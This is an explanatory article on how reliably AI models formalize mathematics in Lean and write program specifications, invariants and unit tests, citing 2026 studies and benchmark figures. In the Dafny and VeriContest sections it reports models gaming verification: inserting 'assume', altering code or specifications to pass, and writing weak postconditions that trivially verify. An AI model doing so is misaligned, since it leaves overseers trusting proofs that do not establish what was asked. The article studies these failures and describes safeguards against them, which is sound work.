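A checker can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, and thought the formal version added nothing to the mathematics. The gap between verifying a proof and understanding it is much wider for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and in late November nobody could explain it in full. Tao ranked the results announced on 20 November by how well people had understood them, from the Euler proof, which was readable, to the written Navier–Stokes proof, which was readable but incomplete, to the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean.

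A written proof that accompanies Lean code may differ from the proof Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in October 2026 that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof, as Torres reports. The theorem still holds, because the kernel checked a proof of it. But Lean did not check the argument in the 166 written pages, so anyone who studies them to learn it has to review it in the usual way.

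Mathlib's maintainers also want general theorems, readable code and little duplication, as well as correct proofs. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude wrote that the Fermat proof would be kept out because it has no comments and about two in five of the theorem statements inside its proof files repeat one in another file word for word. Mathlib does not accept AI reviews, and its human reviewers already have around 3,000 open pull requests. The specification covers nearly everything needed to check whether a proof is correct, but experts still have to do most of the work of deciding whether it should go into the library.

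### Why these cases are favourable

Checking these proofs takes little work because they rely on definitions that many people share. Mathlib's users had defined whole numbers, derivatives and the zeta function for other purposes, and had tested those definitions by proving thousands of theorems with them. V was small because other people had already done most of the validation.

The statements to be proved were also fixed in advance. Fermat's equation has not changed since about 1637, the Clay Institute published its alternatives in 2000, and Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis was public before anyone had a proof. Nobody could adjust a statement to suit the proof a model found. In most software work, people are still deciding what they want while they review the code.

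Finally, a proof only has to establish its statement, and it either does or doesn't. It can be inelegant or 17 million lines long, whereas code has to be maintainable as well as correct.

Famous problems are also an unusually favorable sample. They tend to become famous partly because people can state them briefly, and thousands of mathematicians know what the statement should be. A typical research theorem has more conditions, and far fewer people would notice if one were missing.

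## How often models mistranslate mathematics into formal statements

Most research theorems have not been stated in Lean, and models increasingly write these statements. Autoformalization is translation by a model from ordinary language into a formal language. A translation is faithful if it means what the informal statement was intended to mean, and it is a misformalization if Lean accepts it as well formed but it is not faithful. Researchers usually test a translation first by compiling it, which shows only that the names exist and the types fit together. Proving the translated statement doesn't show that it is faithful either, because Lean certifies only the theorem as written. The more often models mistranslate, the more time an expert has to spend validating each statement.

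### One theorem, three translations

The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. For real numbers, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean translations, all of which compile. This one is faithful:

```
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
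    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as it is at any point y of K.

The second translation leaves out `hne`, the condition that K is not empty. That makes it false, since the empty set is compact and contains no x. It is also a fairly literal translation of the English, because mathematicians rarely exclude the empty set explicitly.

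The third translation keeps every condition but swaps the quantifiers in the last line:

```
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now x can depend on y. Choosing x = y gives f y ≤ f y, which is true of every function, continuous or not, so the statement doesn't imply that f has a maximum.

This third version is the most dangerous because it has a one-line proof that would pass all the comparator's checks. Attempts to prove the second version fail, and anyone who investigates will probably think of the empty set. Inside a longer proof, the third version would do little harm, like a misstated lemma in the Fermat proof, but if it were the final theorem, nobody would have a reason to look at it again.

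Mohammad and Sheikh measured how often a failed proof attempt exposes a mistranslation. They planted errors in correct statements and flagged every statement that an automatic prover could not prove. This caught 62% of the missing conditions but only 46% of the quantifier errors. A successful proof can also be weak evidence that a translation is faithful. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used small models to translate problems, and its manual audit found only about 43% of the proved statements faithful, whereas an automated check had passed 74%.

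### Twenty-eight kinds of error

After reviewing about 2,000 mismatched pairs of informal and formal statements, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, sorted the errors into 28 types. The types fall into three groups:

- Semantic errors change the mathematical content, for example by swapping quantifiers or using the wrong exponent.
- Constraint errors misstate the conditions under which the statement holds, for example by omitting a condition or starting a sum at the wrong number.
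- Implementation errors arise where Lean's rules differ from ordinary notation. Dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, so 1/2 is 0. Subtraction stops at zero, which is how Karazoupis weakened Goldbach's conjecture.

Implementation errors are easy to overlook because the code can look just like the textbook, and model judges seem to have the same difficulty. When Mohammad and Sheikh asked a frontier model to compare statements with their translations, it caught 74% of the planted quantifier errors but only 42% of the planted type-conversion errors.

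### Undergraduate mathematics

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. A translation passed if it compiled and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. There was no answer key because the textbooks contain no Lean code and a statement can have several faithful translations.

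This criterion agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by a separate system. Its mistakes were mostly rejections of translations that people considered correct. Across two audits, people confirmed about 96% of its acceptances but only 77% to 81% of its rejections.

The best of the eight systems was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib, request a draft from a specialized translator and run the Lean compiler. It produced a compiling translation for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted its translations for only 57.7%. Reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected. A majority of reviewers found 54 of them unfaithful, equal to 23.8% of all statements, and the judges had wrongly rejected the other 13. At least 27% of the agent's compiling translations were therefore misformalizations.

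One of the 54 shows how hard an error can be to see. The textbook states that a nonempty set of real matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's version looks equivalent but is false, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

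### What compiler feedback changes

The agent improves its translations by submitting them to Lean, reading the error messages and trying again. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by switching each tool on and off. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed. With compiler feedback alone, it produced 203, of which 127 passed. Feedback nearly tripled the number that passed, but it also raised the number that compiled but failed from 9 to 76.

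A model repairing an error can remove the error message by changing what the statement means. The agent's translations passed 83% of the time when it finished in one or two steps, but only 11.5% of the time when it took 19 to 24. Harder statements take more steps, so the repairs may not explain the whole drop, but a long run is still a useful warning to reviewers.

Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, found a smaller problem when they tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on 186 undergraduate problems. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each translation with a reference statement written by people, and the authors crossed its verdicts with the compiler's. For a single attempt with no feedback, the counts were:

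| | Right meaning | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 95 | 16 |
| Does not compile | 61 | 14 |

The 61 in the lower left get the mathematics right but are invalid Lean, often because the model guessed the name of something in Mathlib. They waste effort but don't mislead anyone, because Lean rejects them. The 16 in the upper right are the misformalizations.

After up to three rounds of feedback, the number of translations that compiled with the right meaning rose from 95 to 131, and the number of misformalizations fell from 16 to 10. Feedback fixed 14 of the original 16 but created 8 new ones, so an expert who had checked the first batch would have to check the repaired batch too. The 2 that feedback didn't fix came from mistakes in the reference statements.

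The two studies differ on whether feedback makes a compiling translation less trustworthy. With feedback, the share of compiling translations that failed the meaning check rose from 17% to 37% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 14% to 7% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. This may be because Zhang's agent could keep trying for up to 24 steps, long after it had made the easy repairs.

### When the judge errs more than the translator

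In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. About 95% of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations. It had previously accepted 21% of its own single-attempt translations.

That left 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2, the judge, had rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each rejection with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the classification. On earlier rejections that people had labelled, this two-stage review had recognized 47 of 57 real errors. It classed only 4 of the 54 new rejections as translation errors, 1 by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by Opus 5.5. It attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook's own statements, and 7 to both.

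Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine pairs of translations, GPT-5.2 accepted one and rejected the other, even though Lean proved them equivalent. The text was identical in one of these pairs, and GPT-5.2 had scored one copy 10 and the other 2.

A short calculation shows why this happens as translators improve. Among the translations that compile, let e be the share that are unfaithful. Let f be the share of faithful translations that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

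e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose that f and m are both 10%:

| Unfaithful translations (e) | Rejected by the judge | Rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 79% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |

When a translator's error rate is 30%, the judge's rejection rate is a tolerable estimate of it. When the error rate is 1%, the rejection rate is about eleven times as high, and even a perfect translator would have 10% of its translations rejected. If a new model halved its errors from 2% to 1%, the rejection rate would fall only from 11.6% to 10.8%. The judge could still rank translators correctly if it treated them all alike, but its rejection rate would not measure how much they had improved.

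Four out of five of the GPT-5.2 agent's rejections pointed to a real error. For the two newer models, an expert would have to read 13 or 14 rejections for each error the review found.

Those 4 errors are about 1% of the newer models' compiling translations. This is a minimum because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The earlier audits imply that the judges missed roughly a tenth of the agent's errors. They missed 2 of 6 errors by Aristotle, a more accurate system from the company Harmonic. The numbers are tiny, but better translators may well make subtler mistakes. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements in training. The newer models' true error rate could be several times 1% and still be far below the agent's.

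### How reliable model judges are

Wang and colleagues tested model judges on errors that a model had planted in correct statements and on naturally occurring errors that experts later found in two older benchmarks.

| Judge | Errors | Share of errors caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | planted | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | natural | 87% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | planted | 85% | 92% |
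| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | natural | 49% | 92% |

GPT-5.2 caught most of the planted and natural errors, but nearly half of its alarms in the natural set were false. A larger share of its alarms were correct in the planted set, and the formula above explains much of the difference, because errors made up three quarters of that set and only about a third of the natural one. Sonnet 4.6 rarely raised a false alarm in the natural set, but it missed half of the errors. The mix of right and wrong statements can't explain those misses, because the share of errors caught is calculated only from the wrong statements. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how well some judges detect natural ones.

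Judges are much worse at identifying an error's type than at noticing the error. On the planted errors, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88 out of 1 for deciding whether a translation was faithful, but 0.48 for choosing among the 28 error types. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) reported scores of 0.73 for the basic verdict and 0.34 overall in a public competition on the same task.

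Human reviewers also make mistakes. Pairs of Zhang's reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time on the translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Lean checks later showed that at least three translations accepted by a majority of reviewers were unfaithful. When the error rate is around 1%, mistakes in the human labels can matter as much as mistakes in the translations.

### Graduate mathematics and new definitions

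Undergraduate statements mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines. More advanced ones often depend on concepts it lacks, so the translator has to write those definitions too. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks and traced which concepts each one depends on. The best system translated 9.8% of the statements correctly, meaning that the result compiled and a model judge found it faithful. The best result was 16.7% for definitions and 2.6% for about 700 items with the longest chains of prerequisites.

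Most of these failures did not compile, so Lean would have rejected them. But about half of the statements that did compile were unfaithful, and in the hardest set 82% were. Missing definitions seem to cause much of the difficulty. The best system got 27.9% of definitions right when Mathlib already contained the concept and 16.8% when it did not. Some of that difference may come from memorization, since models have probably trained on Mathlib.

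Patel and colleagues tested only open models, the largest of which was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, so these are not rates for the strongest models. Their judge was also less reliable on these graduate-level statements, agreeing with human labels 75% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% on two easier benchmarks.

A stronger system was better at producing translations that compiled than at preserving the meaning. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5. The agent retried after each compiler error and got at least part of its translation to compile for 95.5% of the exercises, compared with 44.1% for single attempts by GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 51% of the agent's files faithful, compared with 45% for the single attempts. It rated another 38% of the agent's files partly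 faithful, typically because they captured the main idea but missed some conditions. It rated 4.6% of the agent's files vacuous, compared with 2.2% for the single attempts.

Lee and colleagues did not check Opus 4.7's scores against expert review or rely on the scores to build their dataset. At least two of the team, who are all advanced graduate students or mathematicians with PhDs, checked each exercise they included. They had finished 430 of the 1,966 exercises when they published, and found this checking the most labour-intensive part of the project.

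The table below shows how often compiling translations turned out to be wrong, by difficulty and by model.

| Material | Translator | Compiles | Unfaithful, of those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate textbooks (Zhang) | GPT-5.2 agent, 2025 model | 87% | at least 27% |
| Undergraduate problems (Dai) | DeepSeek V4-Pro with feedback, 2026 model | 76% | 7% |
| Undergraduate textbooks (Zhang) | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | 94% and 96% | at least 0.5% and 1.4% |
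| Graduate algebra (Lee) | GPT-5 agent, August 2025 model | 95.5% | about 49%, including partly faithful |
| Graduate textbooks (Patel) | ReForm 8B, October 2025 model | 19% | about 50% |
| Longest prerequisite chains (Patel) | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 model | 15% | 82% |

Known errors fell from more than a quarter of compiling translations to about 1% on the one set of statements that several generations of models have attempted. The graduate figures are much worse, but they come from older or smaller models, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to harder mathematics and how much to weaker models. Neither MathAtlas nor LEAN-GAP includes results for GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, which would probably do far better than gpt-oss-120b did.

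There is even less evidence for research mathematics. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) presents a system that uses models to translate statements from research papers and then checks whether the results are new. One of the main obstacles was that a translation could compile without being faithful.

Misformalizations are disappearing from undergraduate mathematics. They are more likely to persist in research that needs new definitions, and better translation may not fix this. A definition newly written by a model hasn't been tested the way Mathlib's definitions have, and a mistake in it changes the meaning of every statement that uses it. If a theorem depends on 50 new definitions and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 39%.

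## Models that write program specifications and loop invariants

In a verified program, the specification corresponds to a theorem statement in formal mathematics, and the annotations inside the program correspond to the proof. Models can write both, but an expert only has to read the specification. How much time this saves depends on how often models get specifications wrong and whether automated checks catch the errors.

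### Proving a loop correct

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate it with a method that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n, shown here slightly shortened:

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0                    // precondition
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2       // postcondition
{
  var i := 0;
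  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n            // loop invariant,
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2   // in two clauses
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

Besides a postcondition, the method has a precondition, which is what it may assume about its input, and a loop invariant, which is a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop. The verifier can't run the loop for every possible n, so it proves three things instead:

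1. The invariant holds at the start. Both i and s are 0, so the formula for s gives 0, and 0 ≤ i ≤ n follows from the precondition.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Suppose s = i(i + 1)/2 and i < n. The pass adds i + 1 to s, which gives i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. Since i was less than n, i + 1 is at most n.
3. The invariant implies the postcondition at exit. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, i must equal n, so s = n(n + 1)/2.

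Dafny also proves that the loop ends, here because n − i shrinks on every pass. It translates all of this into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver. The invariant is the hard part to automate. No algorithm can find one for every program, so a person or a model has to supply it.

### Which mistakes the verifier catches

Suppose a model writes `s == i * i` as the second invariant clause. This is true at the start and after one pass, but after two passes i is 2 and s is 3, so the second proof fails and Dafny rejects the clause. If the model instead writes `s >= i`, which is true but too weak, the first two proofs succeed but the third fails, because s ≥ n doesn't imply the formula in the postcondition. Either mistake uses some computing time and requires another attempt.

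If the model makes the same kind of mistake in the postcondition and writes `ensures s >= n`, all three proofs can still succeed, and they would also succeed for a method that just returned n. A wrong precondition can also go undetected. With `requires n >= 10`, the verifier checks the method only for inputs of 10 or more, and with `requires false` it accepts any program.

An expert has to read the precondition, the postcondition and any definitions they use, but can skip the invariants. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) goes further by discarding invariants automatically. It deletes every invariant clause that the verifier can't prove and tries again with the rest, so nobody needs to work out whether a deleted clause was true.

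A reviewer can safely skip the invariants only if the model has not tampered with anything else. A model can use Dafny's `assume` command to make the verifier accept a condition without proof. It can also change the code. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, a model that was supposed to add invariants changed `b := a + 1` to `b := a`. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gave models finished code and specifications and asked only for proofs. GPT-5.5 altered the code or the specification in 36% of its failed attempts.

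Automated checks can guard against this, much as Lean's comparator does. Banerjee and colleagues' system strips out the annotations and compares what remains with the original program. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) lock the approved specification and every definition it depends on, because weakening a definition would weaken the specification without changing its text.

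### The common elements of two lists

A weak postcondition can easily look right. Lahiri's specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which an empty list satisfies, is a good example. In Dafny, a postcondition with this fault would be:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
```

The condition requires every element of the result to be in both lists. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result, [2, 3], satisfies it, but so does [2]. The empty list satisfies it for any input because it has no elements to check, so a method that always returned an empty list would pass.

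The arrow `==>` is a one-way implication, so the specification allows only common elements in the result but doesn't require all of them. Changing it to the two-way `<==>` adds that requirement. The result [2, 2, 3] would still pass, so a user who doesn't want repeats needs another line.

Experts can miss this kind of mistake. One VeriContest problem asks how many large and small burgers would use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices. The answer should be an empty list if no combination works. The draft specification required that if the answer had two numbers, a combination existed, but not the reverse, so it allowed an empty list even when a combination existed. The two expert reviewers disagreed about this specification at first, then added the reverse requirement.

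### How often models get specifications wrong

VeriContest tests models on 1,006 programming-competition problems. They write code in Rust and specifications for Verus, a Rust verifier. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.16%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.43% on code and 27.24% on specifications.

Many of these failures are harmless, because Verus can't read the specification at all. Combining the scores with Xie and colleagues' breakdown of the errors gives the following shares of all 1,006 problems:

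| Model's specification | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57% | 27% |
| Syntax error | 31% | 35% |
| Only the precondition is wrong | 8% | 10% |
| The postcondition is wrong | 4% | 27% |

Among the specifications that Verus could read, about 5% of GPT-5.5's had a wrong postcondition, compared with 42% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5's main difficulty was therefore with Verus's syntax. Opus 4.7 made a similar number of syntax errors, but an expert would have many more wrong postconditions to catch in its specifications.

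Specifications also get worse on harder problems. GPT-5.5's specification score fell from 66.6% on the easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, to 33.3% on the hardest group from Codeforces, a competition site, while its code score was at least 95.8% at every level of difficulty. If this pattern holds for other kinds of software, validating a specification will take longer on harder problems, even when the code is nearly always right.

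In a separate test, the models wrote the specification, code and proof together. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search and proved that it satisfied a postcondition requiring only that the result have two entries. Verus accepted the proof, and the code passed every test, but a method that always returned [7, 7] would also satisfy that postcondition.

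In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often model-written specifications leave out requirements. For 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, four models each turned a plain-language request into a specification and then wrote code that had to satisfy it. The researchers listed the requirements for each problem and used a scoring program to check whether the specification covered them all. With their best method, 75.7% of the programs verified, but only 49.1% verified against a complete specification. About a third of the verified programs therefore had an incomplete specification, though the true share may be lower because the scoring program treats any clause it can't interpret as missing. Programs with incomplete specifications could still be correct, but their proofs don't establish that.

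The gap depends heavily on the language. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four models, verified 90 of the 100 Python programs, 85 of them against a complete specification. In C it verified 77, but only 31 of them against a complete specification. C specifications often have to describe how a program uses memory as well as what it computes.

Repairing code until it verifies doesn't close the gap between verified programs and complete specifications. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number with a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. Better specifications can also lower the verification rate. When Qian and colleagues prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to write fuller specifications in Rust, average coverage of the requirements rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60, probably because the fuller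 specifications were harder to prove. Ranking models by how many programs verify therefore tends to favor weak specifications.

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, tested older models on 303 C functions with VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manage memory directly. Only 31.4% of the models' outputs verified. In 114 of the 909 cases where the models worked from a plain-language description, they wrote a weaker precondition or postcondition than the description called for. They weakened these conditions in only 2 of the 1,818 cases where the input already stated them formally.

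People judged which of these specifications were weaker, and their agreement was only fair, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements came from ambiguity in the plain-language descriptions. An expert who validates a specification faces the same ambiguity, which more careful reading won't always resolve.

An incomplete postcondition can still be useful. Endres and colleagues found in an early study that model-written postconditions caught about one in eight of the bugs they tried from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects.

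### How scoring changes the results

In the studies compared below, the top score for writing specifications ranges from 28% to 96%. The studies use different models, but they also use different tests, give the models different information, and define correctness differently.

*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the tests in an existing benchmark of Lean programming problems harder without changing the problems. A model wrote faulty programs designed to satisfy specifications that other models had written, and the tests gained the wrong outputs that those specifications accepted. The average number of wrong outputs per problem rose from about 13 to 1,114. GPT-5.5's specification score fell by more than a third, from 68.78% to 44.44%, while its code score fell by about a ninth, from 96.83% to 86.24%.

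The problem is probably worse for specifications because their weaknesses are harder to expose. A tester can check code by running it on an input and comparing the output with the right answer. To show that a specification is too weak, the tester has to think of a wrong output that it accepts, and even a poor specification rejects most wrong outputs because they are obviously wrong.

Scoring can also make specifications look worse than they are. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 28.05%, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 164 short problems. The specifications were written in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A specification passed only if a model could prove that it accepted every right answer in a set of tests, which averaged 756 per problem. The proofs were often too difficult for the model. Under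 the same rule, specifications written and reviewed by experts passed on only 50 problems (30.49%), compared with 46 for Gemini's, so Gemini's score was close to the highest that this prover could have confirmed.

The highest score comes from an easier task. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave models 110 working Dafny programs averaging 23 lines. The models also received comments describing each program's purpose, and tests. Dafny checks these tests using only the method's specification, so a postcondition that is too weak can make them fail. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, used together with up to eight attempts, produced annotations that let Dafny verify 98.2% of the programs. Faria and colleagues then compared the preconditions and postconditions with experts' versions by hand and found 96.4% equivalent.

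| Study | What the model sees | What counts as correct | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faria and colleagues | Code, comments and tests | People judge it equivalent to the experts' version | Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 | 96.4% |
| Bai and colleagues, original tests | Problem description | It accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones | GPT-5.5 | 68.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Problem description | The precondition matches the experts', and the postcondition passes tests | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% |
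| Bai and colleagues, harder tests | Problem description | It accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones | GPT-5.5 | 44.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Problem description and code | A model proves that it accepts right outputs, and finds no proof that it accepts wrong ones | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 28.1% |

Showing the model working code helps it write specifications, but can lead it to specify what the code happens to do. In one of Faria and colleagues' programs, the comment described finding the position of a value in a list, but not which position to return if the value appeared more than once. The code returned the first, and the model wrote a postcondition that required the first. That postcondition is too strong because it rejects programs that return a later position, which the comment also allows.

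These scores don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which made very few known errors when translating undergraduate mathematics. Both models would probably do much better than GPT-5.5, at least on syntax.

### Proving programs against a given specification

Models do much better when someone else supplies the specification. DafnyBench, a standard test, has 782 programs with the invariants and other proof hints removed. Banerjee and colleagues' system restored enough of them to verify 86% of the programs. Breen and colleagues raised this to 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro by giving it the verifier's error messages and having it try again, compared with 68.5% in a single attempt. When Qian and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 carefully prepared specifications, it wrote verified code for all 300 of the Java, Rust and Python problems and 91 of the 100 in C. WybeCoder, a 2026 system that writes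 verified programs in Lean, also works from supplied specifications, according to Qian and colleagues' survey of earlier work.

Competition problems are harder. Breen and colleagues translated 250 of them into Dafny, with specifications, and asked their system to write both the program and the proof. It succeeded on 56.4% of the problems overall but only 28% of the hardest group. A single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.6% overall. On a sample of 200 VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5 proved finished code correct in 14.5% of cases after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten. These repeated attempts take computing time but no expert time, because the verifier rejects every failure.

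However, a proof covers only what the specification requires. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified programs on the original competition tests, which limit time and memory. Only 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications did not cover speed, so the system could produce slow programs that were easier to prove correct. Some of the slowness also came from translating Dafny into Python. Competition tests measure speed automatically, but in ordinary software an expert might have to notice the problem.

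Wesselink and colleagues tried the approach on 37 complex algorithms from the research literature, using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. One was the Hopcroft–Tarjan test of whether a network stays connected after the removal of any two points. The model first turned the published description into pseudocode and a specification. After a person reviewed and approved both, the model wrote the invariants and proofs. Many of the algorithms took between a few hours and a few days of interactive work. The model did most of the proving, but the person still had to supervise it after approving the specification, for example by changing the strategy when the model got stuck or by suggesting a proof technique.

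Most of these studies don't measure people's time, but a small trial by Faria and colleagues did. Seven master's students annotated short programs with and without an AI tool. They finished 86% of the tasks with the tool, in an average of 6.2 minutes, and 42% without it, in an average of 11.1 minutes.

The saving is less clear if the expert would otherwise have read only the code. In VeriContest, the median lengths are 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof. An expert who checks only the specification skips the long proof but still reads almost as many lines as a code reviewer. Expert review for the benchmark took about seven minutes per problem. It found 45 specifications that needed correction, and automated tests then found 60 more with postconditions that were too weak. Reviewing the specification instead of the code should save more time for algorithms like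 Hopcroft–Tarjan, where the definition of a correct answer is short and familiar but the code is intricate.

### Training models to write tighter specifications

Verification success is a poor reward for training models to write specifications, because the postcondition `true` always verifies. An earlier project, Re:Form, used feedback from the verifier to train models to write Dafny. With SpecRL, Huang and colleagues added a reward for specifications that reject wrong outputs. They run an existing program to get its real output for each input, and a model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. A specification gets this reward only if the program verifies against it, and the reward depends on the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

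One example is a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. One specification excludes empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. A tighter specification allows empty lists and also requires the result to be in the list if the list is not empty.

| Input | Wrong output | Weaker specification | Tighter specification |
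|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Both specifications verify, so a reward based only on verification would be the same for both. SpecRL scores the first 0.25 and the second 0.75. The model would get the full reward only if it added that the result is −1 for an empty list.

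On a benchmark unlike its training data, a small model trained this way verified 50% more programs and scored 26% higher on completeness than one trained only to imitate examples. SpecRL also outperformed Re:Form-style training on all four base models that Huang and colleagues tried.

SpecRL scores specifications against the existing program, so if the program has a bug, the model gets a higher reward for a specification that requires the buggy behavior. Such a specification still helps verify code that calls the method, because Dafny checks callers using only the method's specification. Using the same reward to find bugs would require an oracle, a source of correct answers that does not depend on the program.

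## Machine-written unit tests as judges of correctness

A unit test, the most common kind of specification in software, also needs an oracle, which is a source of correct results. The test consists of an input, a call that runs the code on that input, and an expected result. In the test `dedupe([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]`, the expected result is the list on the right. A model can write thousands of inputs in minutes, and a computer can run the code on all of them, but the correct result for each input has to come from something other than the code being tested. Software engineers call the difficulty of getting these results the oracle problem.

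### A test that protects a bug

Suppose a shop ships orders of $50 or more free and charges $5 for the rest. A programmer writes:

```
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5
```

The `>` should be `>=`, so the function wrongly charges for an order of exactly $50. A model that works out the expected results by reading the code might write:

```
assert shipping(20) == 5
assert shipping(80) == 0
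assert shipping(50) == 5
```

All three tests pass, and the third records the bug as correct behaviour. A model that works from the shop's rule would write `shipping(50) == 0`, which fails and exposes the bug. If the shop keeps the first model's tests and someone later corrects the function, the third test will fail, and a developer will have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

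Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a model writes tests that treat faulty behaviour as correct. They planted small faults in the code around 145 changes to three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the faulty code, but not the correct version, and wrote a test. In one SciPy case, the fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error.

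Running every test on both versions of the code gives four possible outcomes. The counts below combine the three projects.

| | Passes on the right code | Fails on the right code |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code | 8,545 (52%): misses the fault | 2,482 (15%): protects the fault |
| Fails on the faulty code | 626 (4%): detects the fault | 4,763 (29%): wrong for both versions |

Tools that generate tests usually keep only those that pass on the current code. Such a tool would keep the tests in the top row, more than a fifth of which would fail if the fault were fixed, and discard all 626 tests that detect the fault.

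Charoosaei and colleagues followed the bad tests through later changes to each project, and 83% to 91% still protected the same fault at the end. Tests written by the projects' developers eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy but less than 8% in Qiskit and pandas.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it was given only the code. A stronger model that was also given the requirement would probably write fewer tests that accept faulty behavior as correct.

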